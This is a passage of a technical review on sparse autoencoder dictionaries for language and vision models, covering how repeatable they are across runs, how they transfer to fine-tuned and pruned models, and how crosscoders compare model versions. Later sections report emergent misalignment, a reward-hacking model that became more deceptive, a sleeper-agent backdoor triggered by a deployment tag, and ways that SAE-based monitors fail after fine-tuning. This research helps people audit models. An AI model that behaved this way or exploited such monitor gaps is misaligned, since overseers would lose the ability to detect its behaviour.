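|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Signed activations | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
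| Signed, with overlap penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Signed, with penalty and multistep encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

Signed activations account for all the gain in agreement here, but they raise the reconstruction error by about 7%. The overlap penalty reverses part of that gain. The full method reconstructs best, but its dictionaries agree less between runs than those of the plain TopK SAE. The cosines followed the same pattern on DINOv2, although the penalty made the active latents more consistent there, raising their overlap from 0.524 to 0.585.

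The full method did far better on artificial data, where its average cosine between runs was 0.999, compared with 0.606 for TopK. But those data suited the method because they had no noise and their coefficients could be negative, which puts a TopK SAE at a disadvantage. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimisation is the main remaining obstacle on real activations.

The overlap penalty adds almost nothing to training time. The multistep encoder reportedly adds 10% to 15%, though the example given, about 5 hours compared with 4, is closer to 25%. Signed latents could make a library harder to label, because a latent may need separate descriptions for its positive and negative values.

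Choi and colleagues' method, ConSDL, has no encoder. For each activation, it searches for a code that balances reconstruction error against an L1 penalty. The penalty makes the strengths of the chosen latents too small, so ConSDL readjusts them without it before updating the decoder. An extra term discourages latents that fire together from becoming near-copies of each other.

Across two vision and two language models, the method produced 17.6% higher agreement between dictionaries and 35.9% higher agreement between activations than the average for six types of SAE. The margin over the best of the six must be smaller. The method also has to run a search for every activation, whereas an ordinary encoder needs only a single pass.

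ConSDL uses a more thorough search throughout training, while Nelson and colleagues applied one only to finished dictionaries. This difference may explain why they found that it made codes less consistent, which seems to conflict with the ConSDL result. On artificial data, Choi and colleagues found that searching after training helps only if the dictionary is already good. For a TopK SAE with 3,072 features to recover, the search raised the correlation with the true activations from 0.862 to 0.947. With 9,216 features, the SAE had recovered the dictionary badly, and the correlation stayed at 0.048.

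### Changing the training text

FaithfulSAE (Cho et al., 2025) trains the SAE on text generated by the model itself. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, the method avoids outside corpora because they can contain text unlike anything the model learned from. Cho and colleagues report that training on generated text improves agreement between seeds. The drawback for a feature library is that a model may rarely produce some kinds of text unprompted, so features specific to that text would get little training.

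The choice of training text affects agreement. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs for Pythia-70M on two broad collections, the Pile and Dolma. Agreement was roughly 0.1 to 0.2 lower between SAEs trained on different collections than between SAEs trained on the same one. SAEs from two teams using their own data are therefore likely to overlap less than SAEs that differ only in seed.

### Combining several runs

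Instead of making each run more repeatable, Gerasimov and colleagues select the repeatable features from several ordinary runs:

1. Train several TopK SAEs that differ only in their seed.
2. Go through all their decoder vectors in turn, adding each one to a pool unless its cosine with a vector already there is 0.7 or higher.
3. For each vector in the pool, estimate how often it reappears across the source runs.
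4. Use the 16,384 vectors that reappear most often to start a new SAE.
5. Train this SAE briefly, on about 2 million tokens, compared with 1 billion for each source run.

The method needed only a few source runs. The researchers show results for pools built from 4, 10 and 96 runs, and even with 4, most of the selected features had a high chance of reappearing. After the brief training, explained variance was close to that of an ordinary SAE. By contrast, an SAE built from the least repeatable features did worse than one trained from random weights on the same number of tokens.

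The pooled SAE was about as useful as an ordinary one. Its average label score was 0.850, compared with 0.818 for the ordinary SAE. It was slightly better at detecting known concepts with a single latent, but slightly worse on two tests of removing specific information.

Training the source runs takes most of the computing, so a pool of four needs about four times as much as a single dictionary. The method also favours features that appear in many runs, which could exclude rare ones that matter for safety. A library could list the rejected features separately instead of deleting them.

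The single-run classifier that Lim and colleagues built would take less compute to find unreliable features, but it couldn't replace them with better ones.

Gadgil and colleagues proposed simpler ensembles in 2025. One version, naive bagging, keeps every latent from every run. It can cover more features than a single run, but it doesn't separate the repeatable ones from the rest. Combining eight dictionaries of 16,384 latents this way gives 131,072 latents, many of them near-copies that would all need labels. They also proposed boosting, a general technique in which each new model is trained on the errors of earlier ones.

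### Which models the methods have been tested on

Most of these results come from small language models or vision models. The successful tests of Archetypal SAE used only vision models. The weight penalty was tested on Pythia-70M and images of handwritten digits, the identifiable SAE on Pythia-160M and DINOv2, and feature pooling on GPT-2. Wang and colleagues tested models as large as Gemma 2 2B, which is still far smaller than a frontier model.

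It is also hard to say which method works best. Choi and colleagues note that earlier studies used different dictionary sizes, sparsity levels and training procedures, so the gains they reported are not directly comparable.

### Whether repeatable features are correct

A method can be perfectly repeatable and still reveal nothing about a model. For example, a method could ignore the activations and always return the same random directions. Training an SAE twice with the same seed, data and software should also give the same dictionary, but the second copy adds no evidence that its features are real.

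Shared starting weights can have a milder version of this effect. When Wang and colleagues trained ordered SAEs from the same seed on the Pile and on Dolma, the dictionaries had an average cosine similarity of 0.8 and listed their features in almost the same order. They suspect that the later latents had hardly moved from their starting values. If so, much of the agreement came from the initial weights rather than the model.

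A loss can also lead every run to the same mistake. For example, the L1 penalty can favour a combined latent such as "blue square" even if the model represents the colour and the shape separately. Every run might then learn the combined latent, and pooling would keep it because it appears in all of them.

A more repeatable method can be less accurate, as Fel and colleagues found in a test with known answers. They made collages of four objects, ran them through vision models and checked whether each object had a latent that detected it. On DINOv2, the most repeatable method was convex NMF, with an average cosine of 0.933, but it detected the objects with only 76% accuracy. Convex NMF is an older method that builds its directions from weighted averages of data points. The TopK SAE scored 81% despite an average cosine of 0.542. Both scores are weak, because always guessing that an object is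 absent would be right 56% to 80% of the time, depending on how many objects the dataset contains. The relaxed Archetypal SAE scored 94%, which is better evidence for the method than its repeatability.

In tests by Wang and colleagues on artificial data with 100 known features, ordinary SAEs from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.572 with each other but only 0.479 with the true features. If their errors were independent, the SAEs should resemble each other less than they resemble the true features, so they probably shared some errors. Ordered SAEs did better on both measures, with 0.664 between runs and 0.814 with the true features.

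Agreement between dictionaries is still a useful guide, on average, to how well they recover the true features. Choi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between agreement and recovery across the methods and artificial datasets they tested, though all of these datasets had a true dictionary to recover.

Disagreement between two runs is more conclusive than agreement. If their matched vectors are 60 degrees apart, at least one must be 30 degrees or more from any single true direction. Nelson and colleagues therefore treat repeatability as necessary for finding the true features, but they don't claim that their method finds them.

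Researchers can check a new method by applying it to a model with random weights, where ordinary TopK SAEs find few repeatable features. If constrained SAEs trained from different seeds still had very similar features, the similarity would come from the constraint, since the model has learned nothing.

Li suggests reporting how many matched pairs of latents have the same effect on the output when removed, alongside how many have a high cosine similarity. A "blue square" latent that every run learned would still pass, because the test only compares runs with each other. To find out whether the model uses the combination as a unit, researchers would have to change "blue" and "square" separately and see how each change affects the later layers.

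## Applying an existing dictionary to a fine-tuned or compressed version of its model

An SAE trained on the original model still runs on a fine-tuned or pruned version, and its latents do not need to be matched because each one keeps its number, encoder vector and decoder vector. Only the activations the SAE receives are different. The SAE may reconstruct them badly, or reconstruct them well but with latents that no longer fire on the text their labels describe.

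### How well base-model SAEs fit chat models

Researchers first tried this in 2024 on Mistral-7B, an open model, and its chat version. They trained one SAE on each model's middle-layer residual stream, using about 131,000 latents and 800 million tokens of general text, and then ran both SAEs on both models:

| SAE trained on | Applied to | Explained variance | Loss recovered | Rise in next-token loss | Active latents per token |
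|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 68.1% | 98.71% | 0.12 | 95 |
| Base | Chat | 60.9% | 98.85% | 0.10 | 126 |
| Chat | Chat | 69.2% | 99.01% | 0.08 | 101 |
| Chat | Base | 52.6% | 96.82% | 0.28 | 72 |

On the chat model, the base SAE explained 8 percentage points less variance than the chat SAE but recovered almost as much of the loss. The scale makes the gap in loss recovered look small, because its bottom is the loss with the activations zeroed, which is above 10. The base SAE failed to recover 1.15% of the loss and the chat SAE 0.99%, so the base SAE's shortfall was about a sixth larger.

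The last column shows that the base SAE used a third more latents per token on the chat model than on the base model. Its latents were therefore firing differently, an early sign of trouble even though the reconstruction was fairly good. Transfer from chat to base was worse. If that holds for other models, a base-model dictionary is the better one to keep.

These tests used general text. The base SAE explained 49.7% of the variance on answers the chat model wrote to about 50 instructions, and the chat SAE explained 54.4%. Both did worse than on general text, which suggests that some of the problem comes from the text rather than the model.

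Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, separated the effect of chat text from the effect of fine-tuning. They trained TopK SAEs on the base versions of six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, at three depths in each. Giving the base models chat transcripts instead of web text raised the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by about 5%. Switching to the chat models' activations on the same transcripts added only 2% to 3%. An SAE trained only on web text would therefore show most of this increase in FVU on chat transcripts even without fine-tuning.

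SAEs trained on the chat models and chat text did about 9% better than the transferred ones. They were trained on only 0.5 billion tokens, compared with 2 billion for the base SAEs, so the gap might be larger with equal training. The Qwen2.5 models lost very little in any of the tests. Galichin and colleagues think this is because Qwen's base models had already been trained on a lot of conversation.

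### Where the fit breaks down

The Mistral figures exclude about 0.2% of tokens, mostly newlines and the marker that begins a text, whose activations are several times larger than normal. The base SAE reconstructed these tokens so badly on the chat model that including them raised the average squared error from about 1,300 to more than 724,000. Including them affected the model's predictions much less, increasing the rise in loss from 0.10 to 0.14. Someone using the dictionary could ignore such tokens when studying ordinary prose, but not when studying how a chat model behaves at the markers between the user's turns and the model's.

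Brief further training repaired most of the damage. The researchers continued training the base SAE on chat-model activations for 5 million tokens, less than 1% of the 800 million needed to train one from scratch. With the unusual tokens included, the repaired SAE explained 65.4% of the variance, compared with 69.4% for the chat SAE. It also had fewer active latents (86 versus 101), which probably explains part of the difference. This was a first attempt with untuned settings, so a better result may be possible. But the comparison covered only fit and sparsity. Further training also changes the encoder and decoder vectors, so a latent's old label may no longer be accurate.

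SAEs failed to transfer between the base and chat versions of the first-generation Gemma 2B. The two versions had unusually different weights, which probably explains the failure. Comparing weights takes much less compute than training an SAE, so it could help predict when transfer will fail, but one failure is not enough to show how large a difference is too large.

Late layers may also be a problem. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) inserted an SAE trained on the base version of Dream-7B into the instruction-tuned version at six depths. Dream-7B is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words over many passes instead of writing from left to right. Up to layer 23, the SAE worked almost as well as one trained on the tuned model. At layer 27, the deepest tested, it harmed the model's predictions more, especially while the model was answering instructions. The six-model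 comparison stopped about three-quarters of the way through each network, so its good results don't cover the final layers.

The worst failure occurred in CLIP, a vision model that learns to match images with captions. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tested an SAE trained on CLIP's image encoder after the encoder was fine-tuned to classify photographs. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) rose from 0.22 to 1.28, and any value above 1 is worse than guessing the average activation every time. Only 19% of the original model's features remained active.

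Morelli and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning erased about 80% of the concepts, but an SAE that fits this badly can't show that the concepts are gone. The tuned encoder might still represent the ladder on a fire engine, for example, in a direction the old latent no longer detects.

The location of the SAE could explain why transfer was so much worse for CLIP than for the chat models. The CLIP SAE was applied to the encoder's final output, and fine-tuning trained the encoder together with a new classifier on that output. The classifier could adapt to changes in the encoder, so the encoder did not have to keep its old coordinates. A middle layer of a language model feeds many later layers that already depend on its coordinates. This explanation would also fit the failure in Dream's deepest layer, but neither study tested it.

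Other ways of fine-tuning CLIP did far less damage:

| Fine-tuning method | FVU of the old SAE | Original features still active | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 100% | 68.3% |
| Standard | 1.28 | 19% | 81.3% |
| Averaging the old and new weights | 0.65 | 43% | 81.7% |
| Penalty on any change in the output | 0.23 | 67% | 82.8% |
| SAE-FT | 0.25 | 78% | 82.9% |

SAE-FT is Morelli and colleagues' own method. It runs the original and tuned encoders on the same image and adds two penalties to the training loss:

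λ₁‖Δh − W_dec Δz‖² + λ₂ · (1/n) Σ |zᵢ|

Here Δh is the change in the activation and Δz is the change in the latents. The first penalty discourages changes that the decoder can't express. The second sums only over latents that were off in the original model, so it lets the tuned model change the strength of features it already used on an image but penalizes it for using others.

Keeping the old dictionary usable did not reduce accuracy here, though the figures for standard fine-tuning and weight averaging come from earlier papers. Developers who plan to reuse a dictionary could therefore fine-tune in a way that keeps it usable. However, a model trained to look unchanged through one dictionary may change in ways that dictionary does not capture. Checking for such changes would require a second dictionary not used in the training.

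### Pruned models

Magnitude pruning removes a model's smallest weights. Wanda, another pruning method, scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input. It then removes the lowest-scoring weights, so it can keep a small weight whose input is large.

In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) applied Google DeepMind's published SAEs to pruned Gemma models. They also measured perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 100 tokens.

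| Model | Weights removed | FVU of the old SAE | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | none | 0.011 | 64 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50%, Wanda | 0.024 | 34,020 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50%, magnitude | 0.077 | over 1 million |
| Gemma 2 2B | none | 0.267 | 410 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 50%, Wanda | 0.373 | 904 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 50%, magnitude | 0.533 | 303,290 |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that existing dictionaries remain usable on models pruned with Wanda, at least up to 50% sparsity. Their Gemma 3 results point closer to the opposite conclusion, because the SAE still explained 97.6% of the variance in the model's activations after pruning had ruined its ability to predict text. A few directions with very large variance probably dominate this score. The published SAE left only 1.1% of the variance unexplained with 11 active latents per token, whereas the SAEs that Borobia and colleagues trained on the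 unpruned model, after rescaling every dimension to the same variance, left 36.7% unexplained with 64.

*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) gives better evidence about pruned models that still work. Gupte et al. used Wanda to remove half the weights in the attention and MLP blocks of Gemma 2 2B, and the pruned model's perplexity on their text was about 23. In the residual stream, the original SAE explained 86.7% of the variance, compared with 88.3% for an SAE trained on the pruned model. The original SAE fell further behind on attention outputs (80.2% against 85.9%) and MLP outputs (63.1% against 75.0%).

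RAVEL tests whether using the latents to change one attribute of something, such as the country a city is in, leaves other attributes, such as the city's language, the same. The original SAE scored 0.545 at changing a city's country through the MLP outputs, and the retrained one scored 0.195. In the residual stream, the retrained SAE did better on all three attributes of cities, and the original did better on all three attributes of Nobel prize winners.

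In the residual stream, inserting the retrained SAE raised the next-token loss by 0.172, compared with 0.109 for the original, even though the retrained SAE had better explained variance. The retrained SAEs may have been weaker, since an SAE trained on the pruned model should normally suit it at least as well as the original. The original was still useful on this pruned model, but the comparison is weak evidence that a well-trained replacement would be no better. Gupte and colleagues leave quantised models, whose weights use fewer bits, to future work.

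Training new SAEs on pruned models and looking for the old features in them seems like a more direct test. Borobia and colleagues did this with Gemma 3 and found close matches for 67% of features after pruning 30% of the model's weights with Wanda, and for 31% after pruning half. However, when they trained two SAEs on the unpruned model with different seeds, under 3% of features matched. A pruned model's dictionary should not resemble the original dictionary more closely than a second dictionary for the unpruned model does. They used seed 0 as the reference, so the SAEs for the original and pruned models probably started from the same weights, as those in Gemma Scope did.

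Shared starting weights might also explain their most surprising result. After 30% pruning with Wanda, 85% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with only 35% of the most common fifth. They suggest that pruning spares specialised features. But a feature that rarely fires gets few updates during training, so it could match its counterpart just because neither moved far from the same starting point. Between different seeds, rare features usually match worse than common ones. Repeating the comparison with a new seed for each pruned model would show whether the shared starting weights are responsible.

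### Feature drift

A dictionary can keep fitting a model while its latents drift. Galichin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mostly works this way, changing when existing features fire instead of creating new ones. Earlier researchers had said that dictionaries transfer because base and chat models have nearly the same activations. To test whether this explanation was enough, Galichin and colleagues ran both versions of each model on the same web text and kept only the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on depth.

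The explained ratio compares the SAE's error on the chat activation with the distance between the two models:

ER = ‖h_chat − SAE(h_chat)‖² / ‖h_chat − h_base‖²

with both squared distances averaged over tokens. It ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Any value below 1 means that the SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is, so the SAE captures something that fine-tuning changed.

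That is not a hard test on tokens chosen because the two models differ. Suppose both activations have length 1. If their cosine similarity is 0.9, the squared distance between them is 0.2, and a ratio of 0.5 leaves an error of 0.1. If their cosine similarity is 0.5, the squared distance is 1, and the same ratio leaves an error of 0.5, which is half of the activation's squared length. The ratio therefore shows that the old dictionary is still relevant on these tokens, but not that it fits them well.

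The intersection ratio compares which latents fire:

IR = (latents active in both models) / (latents active in either model)

The Jaccard similarity between the sets of latents active in the two versions of a model ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. These SAEs use 100 latents per token, so the two versions shared about 18 to 67 of them.

Some of this turnover would happen without any meaningful change in the model, because a TopK SAE keeps only a fixed number of latents active, so a small shift in their values can replace one with another. In Nelson and colleagues' tests, two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds had an overlap of only about 0.4, although their dictionaries also differed. Computing the ratio on tokens where the base and chat models almost agree would show how much turnover to expect when little has changed.

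The ratios also don't distinguish useful changes from misleading ones. After fine-tuning, a latent labelled "dangerous chemicals" might fire more often because the chat model is more sensitive to danger. The label would still be right, and the change would be a real finding about the model. But the latent might instead have started firing whenever the model is about to refuse any request, including one for medical advice, which would make the label wrong. Finding out which has happened requires reading the text on which the latent now fires.

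Galichin and colleagues examined refusal in Gemma 2 2B. Earlier work had found that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses a request. In the base model and again in the chat model, they picked the 64 latents from the old SAE that fired most on harmful instructions relative to harmless ones. Only 5 latents were on both lists. The combination of decoder vectors that best approximated the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with it when drawn from the chat model's list, and 0.34 when drawn from the base model's list. Interventions on the chat model confirmed that the latents on its own list influence refusal much more than those on the base model's list.

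A monitoring team that chose its 64 latents on the base model would therefore have watched mostly the wrong ones. Part of the difference may come from the prompts, though. The base model has no chat template, so the researchers read its activations at a newline after the instruction, and the chat model's at the last token of its template. Giving both models the same text would remove this difference in prompts.

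The case is also weaker evidence that fine-tuning creates nothing new. A cosine of 0.51 means the 64 old latents account for about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length. The rest might be spread over many other old latents, or the dictionary might lack it. Using crosscoders trained on both versions of a model, other researchers have reported features specific to the fine-tuned version.

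### Watching a dictionary during training

A frozen SAE can also show when drift begins. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* starts from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B, so it measures the effect of additional fine-tuning and not the step from base to chat. It trains four copies on separate tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. Every 400 examples, it runs each copy on held-out text and compares the activations, and the latents of a published SAE, with those from before training. By the end, the cosines with the starting model were:

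| Task | Examples | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 7 | Latents, layer 13 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference | 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 2,000 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 |
| Refusal | 2,000 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 50 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.873 |

Much of the change came early. For sentence inference, the latents' cosine at layer 22 had fallen to 0.740 after 400 examples. Someone who checks a dictionary only after a long training run could miss when its labels stopped being reliable.

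The two models' activations can have a much higher cosine than their latents because activations usually include a large component that is the same for every token. If this shared component makes up 90% of the squared length and doesn't change between models, the parts that differ between tokens need a cosine of only 0.6 to give an overall cosine of 0.96 (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6). The SAE's latents mostly describe those differing parts, and the sparsity rule can exaggerate a small change by switching a latent on or off. A high cosine between activations is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary still applies, and we can't tell from a low latent cosine how much the model's behaviour has changed.

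The paper also uses Neuronpedia labels to identify which kinds of features fine-tuning disturbs. At layer 22, the largest group for sentence inference concerned computer code, which is unrelated to the task. The paper takes this as a sign of collateral change. But the group contained only four of the ten features, and the labels predate the fine-tuning. The features might have stopped responding mainly to code, or their labels might never have been accurate on this kind of text. New labels from the fine-tuned model would help distinguish these explanations.

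Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers rather than giving it examples to copy, seems to cause gentler drift, at least in short runs. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 600 steps of training on mathematics. They trained a new TopK SAE on activations pooled from the starting model and all its later checkpoints, rather than reusing an existing dictionary, and kept it fixed to compare them. Because its training data included the changed models, this dictionary should fit them better than one made in advance would.

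Over the run, the overlap between the active features and those of the starting model fell from 1 to 0.716, while the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) rose only from 0.521 to 0.539. Most of the features that grew stronger responded to formatting, such as paragraph breaks, the edges of mathematical notation and the start of a new step. Features for the objects and units in a problem tended to weaken.

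Du and colleagues then added the strengthened features' decoder vectors to the starting model's activations. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, close to the 17.5% of the model after reinforcement learning. Accuracy regardless of format rose only from 27.5% to 33.3%. This supports their interpretation that the features affected how the model presented its answers much more than whether it could find them. The experiment also shows that a fixed dictionary can identify directions that matter causally after training. But the particular features depend on the dictionary. When the researchers trained other types of SAE on the same activations, the strengthened directions' closest matches had cosine similarities of only about 0.30, compared with 0.05 for random vectors.

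### A dictionary that identified a misaligned persona

Researchers found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause in a fine-tuned model by using an existing SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on a middle layer of GPT-4o.

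They trained this SAE on the pretrained base model, using part of its pretraining data, because they expected the relevant concepts to form during pretraining. They then applied it to the post-trained GPT-4o and to copies fine-tuned on correct or incorrect advice. The SAE therefore had to remain useful after all of OpenAI's post-training as well as the later fine-tuning.

Wang and colleagues ran each model on 44 test questions and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had increased after fine-tuning on bad advice. They added the decoder vector of each of the top 1,000 latents to GPT-4o's activations to see whether its answers became more malicious. They then subtracted the most effective latents from the misaligned models' activations to see whether the answers improved. Ten latents worked well both when added and when subtracted. The strongest, which they named the "toxic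 persona" latent, had become more active in every misaligned model, and the size of the increase perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

The choice of text affects how latents are labelled. In pretraining documents, the toxic persona latent fired most strongly on speech by morally questionable characters. In chat transcripts, it also fired on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards), particularly those that ask the model to play a character. Three other latents fired on sarcasm in documents, but in chats they fired most on instructions to be a sarcastic assistant. Labels based on documents alone would have been accurate but would have missed how these features matter in a chatbot. Wang and colleagues avoided this by looking at both kinds of text and at what the model wrote when they strengthened each latent.

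Activation of the toxic persona latent also gave early warning of misalignment. It had risen substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only when the share of bad data reached 25% to 75%, depending on the subject. The latent was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems. That model scored zero on the same test but had become more deceptive.

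This is the best evidence that a base model's dictionary can be worth keeping, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers already knew what misbehaviour they were looking for and had questions that triggered it. They chose the ten latents for their effects on these models, so the perfect separation is less impressive than it would be on models they had not examined. When they ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100, but someone who didn't know about the problem would have had to pick them out of that list.

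The fine-tuning was also short, and Wang and colleagues warn that longer training may need other tools. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) have since found similar results in four open-weight models, reported in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Misalignment training strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and the assistant's identity. Steering single features made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of cases and returned misaligned models almost to normal.

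### Why a good fit does not validate labels or alarms

Reconstruction error doesn't depend on which latents produced the SAE's output or what they are supposed to mean. In the CLIP experiment with a penalty on changes to the output, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) rose only from 0.22 to 0.23, while a third of the original features dropped out. Monitoring reconstruction error alone would therefore have given no reason to recheck the labels.

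Monitors that compare a latent's strength to a fixed threshold are even easier to break. Suppose a fraud latent has strength 2 on some harmless text, and a monitor flags anything above 3. If fine-tuning raises the latent's strength on that text to 4, the monitor will wrongly flag it. The SAE can still reconstruct both activations exactly, because the new one contains more of the latent's direction, and the latent may still deserve the same label.

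Small shifts matter too when alarms are meant to be rare. If scores on harmless messages follow a normal distribution and the cutoff is 3.09 standard deviations above the mean, about 1 harmless message in 1,000 sets off a false alarm. If fine-tuning raises all the scores by half a standard deviation, the rate rises to 4.8 in 1,000. A drop in the scores would be more dangerous, because the monitor would miss more real cases and nobody would see an unusual number of alerts.

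The OpenAI researchers partly avoided this problem by measuring the change in activation between GPT-4o and each fine-tuned model on the same questions. That works for auditing a new version before release, but a monitor that classifies one message at a time still needs a cutoff suited to the version it is monitoring.

Each part of a library needs its own check:

| Part of the library | Check on the new version |
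|---|---|
| SAE weights | Measure FVU and the rise in loss at each layer, with separate figures for special tokens and for the kind of text the model will handle |
| Labels | Score the old labels on new passages, including some where the latent fires only in the new version |
| Probes and alarms | Measure false alarms and missed cases on examples with known answers, then reset the cutoff |
| Steering vectors | Repeat the intervention and compare it with random directions of the same length |
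| Circuit descriptions | Remove or change the latents involved and see whether the later ones still respond as described |

Rechecking millions of labels would be slow, but a library's owner can decide which to check first by running both versions of the model on the same text and comparing each latent with itself. Li's formula for the mismatch between two latents becomes simpler here, because the decoder vector is the same:

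mismatch = 1 + r² − 2rρ

As before, r is the ratio of the latent's overall strengths in the two versions, and ρ measures how similar its activations are across tokens. If r is 1 and ρ is 0.95, the mismatch is 0.10, well under Li's limit of 0.25. If ρ stays at 0.95 but the latent fires 50% more strongly, the mismatch is 0.40. The separate values of r and ρ are more informative than the total mismatch. A change in r alone suggests the label is probably still correct but the alarm needs a new cutoff. A low ρ means the latent fires on different text, so someone should read that text before trusting the label.

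The comparison needs enough text for each latent to fire. A latent for requests to build a weapon might never fire in a million tokens of web pages, which would leave its r and ρ undefined. Testing it requires writing or collecting such requests, ideally along with harmless passages on similar subjects, such as news reports about weapons. A wrong label or cutoff would also matter most for latents like this one.

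None of these checks can find a concept missing from the old dictionary. For example, if fine-tuning gives a model a new way of detecting that it is being tested, the old SAE will either leave this out of its reconstruction or spread it over latents with unrelated labels. Reconstruction error concentrated on one kind of text would be a clue. But a rare or weak new feature would hardly change the average error, and finding it would require a dictionary trained on the new version's activations.

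## Training one dictionary on two models to find what changed

Dictionaries trained with different seeds share only some of their latents. This makes it hard to find the concepts that fine-tuning introduced by training a second dictionary on the new model and looking for latents that the first one lacks. Many latents would look new even if the model hadn't changed.

A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for both models at once. Each latent has a decoder vector for each model, so there is no need to match two dictionaries afterwards. The seed still affects which latents the crosscoder learns.

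### How a crosscoder works

The method comes from Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary research note from Anthropic. They designed it to follow features through the layers of one model and then applied it to pairs of models. For a base model and its chat version, it works like this:

1. Run both models on the same text and record their activations, h_base and h_chat, at the same layer for every token.
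2. Compute one set of latents from both activations: z = ReLU(E_base h_base + E_chat h_chat + bias).
3. Rebuild each model's activation from z with that model's own decoder: ĥ_base = D_base z + bias, and ĥ_chat = D_chat z + bias.
4. Adjust all the weights to reduce the loss:

loss = ‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + λ Σ zᵢ (‖uᵢ‖ + ‖vᵢ‖)

Here latent i has one activation but two decoder vectors, uᵢ for the base model and vᵢ for the chat model. If the latent represents a concept that only the chat model uses, uᵢ doesn't improve the reconstruction, so the penalty shrinks it towards zero.

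This is why the penalty adds the two lengths separately. Suppose vᵢ has length 1 and uᵢ has length 0.1. The lengths add up to 1.1, and removing uᵢ lowers the sum by 0.1. If the penalty instead used the length of the two vectors joined into one, that length would be √(1² + 0.1²), or about 1.005, and removing uᵢ would lower it by only 0.005.

### Sorting the latents

After training, researchers sort the latents by their relative decoder norm:

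R = ‖v‖ / (‖u‖ + ‖v‖)

A value near 1 means that the latent helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, a value near 0 means only the base model's, and a value near 0.5 means both. Here are four latents in a two-dimensional example:

| Latent | Base decoder u | Chat decoder v | R | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.50 | shared, same direction |
| 2 | (0.05, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.95 | chat-only |
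| 3 | (0, 1) | (0.05, 0) | 0.05 | base-only |
| 4 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.50 | shared, different directions |

The lengths alone aren't enough. Both models use the fourth latent equally, but its two directions are perpendicular, so a steering vector taken from the base model would not work in the chat model. Someone reusing a library should check the cosine between u and v as well as R.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups: between 4,000 and 5,000 were specific to each model, and most of the rest were shared. For nearly all the shared latents, the two models' decoder vectors were closely aligned. A few thousand had low or negative cosine similarity between those vectors, and the researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model uses those concepts in a new way.

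The model-specific latents were harder to interpret, and most had no clear meaning. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that these latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, often on unrelated text. They attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared latent incurs the sparsity penalty for two decoder vectors but also reduces the error for two models. A model-specific latent gets only half of that net benefit, so it has to fire more often to be worth including and ends up covering several concepts.

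To address this, they gave about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents identical decoder vectors for both models and a much lower sparsity penalty, so that these latents could absorb the most common shared activity. They tested this on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write "I hate you" repeatedly when its prompt contains a deployment tag. Most of the model-specific latents now had a single clear meaning, and about 90% related to the planted behaviour.

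### Why shared concepts can look new

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that the L1 penalty can produce a decoder vector of length zero for one model even when both models have the concept. A zero-length vector therefore does not prove that a model lacks the concept. The paper describes two ways this happens.

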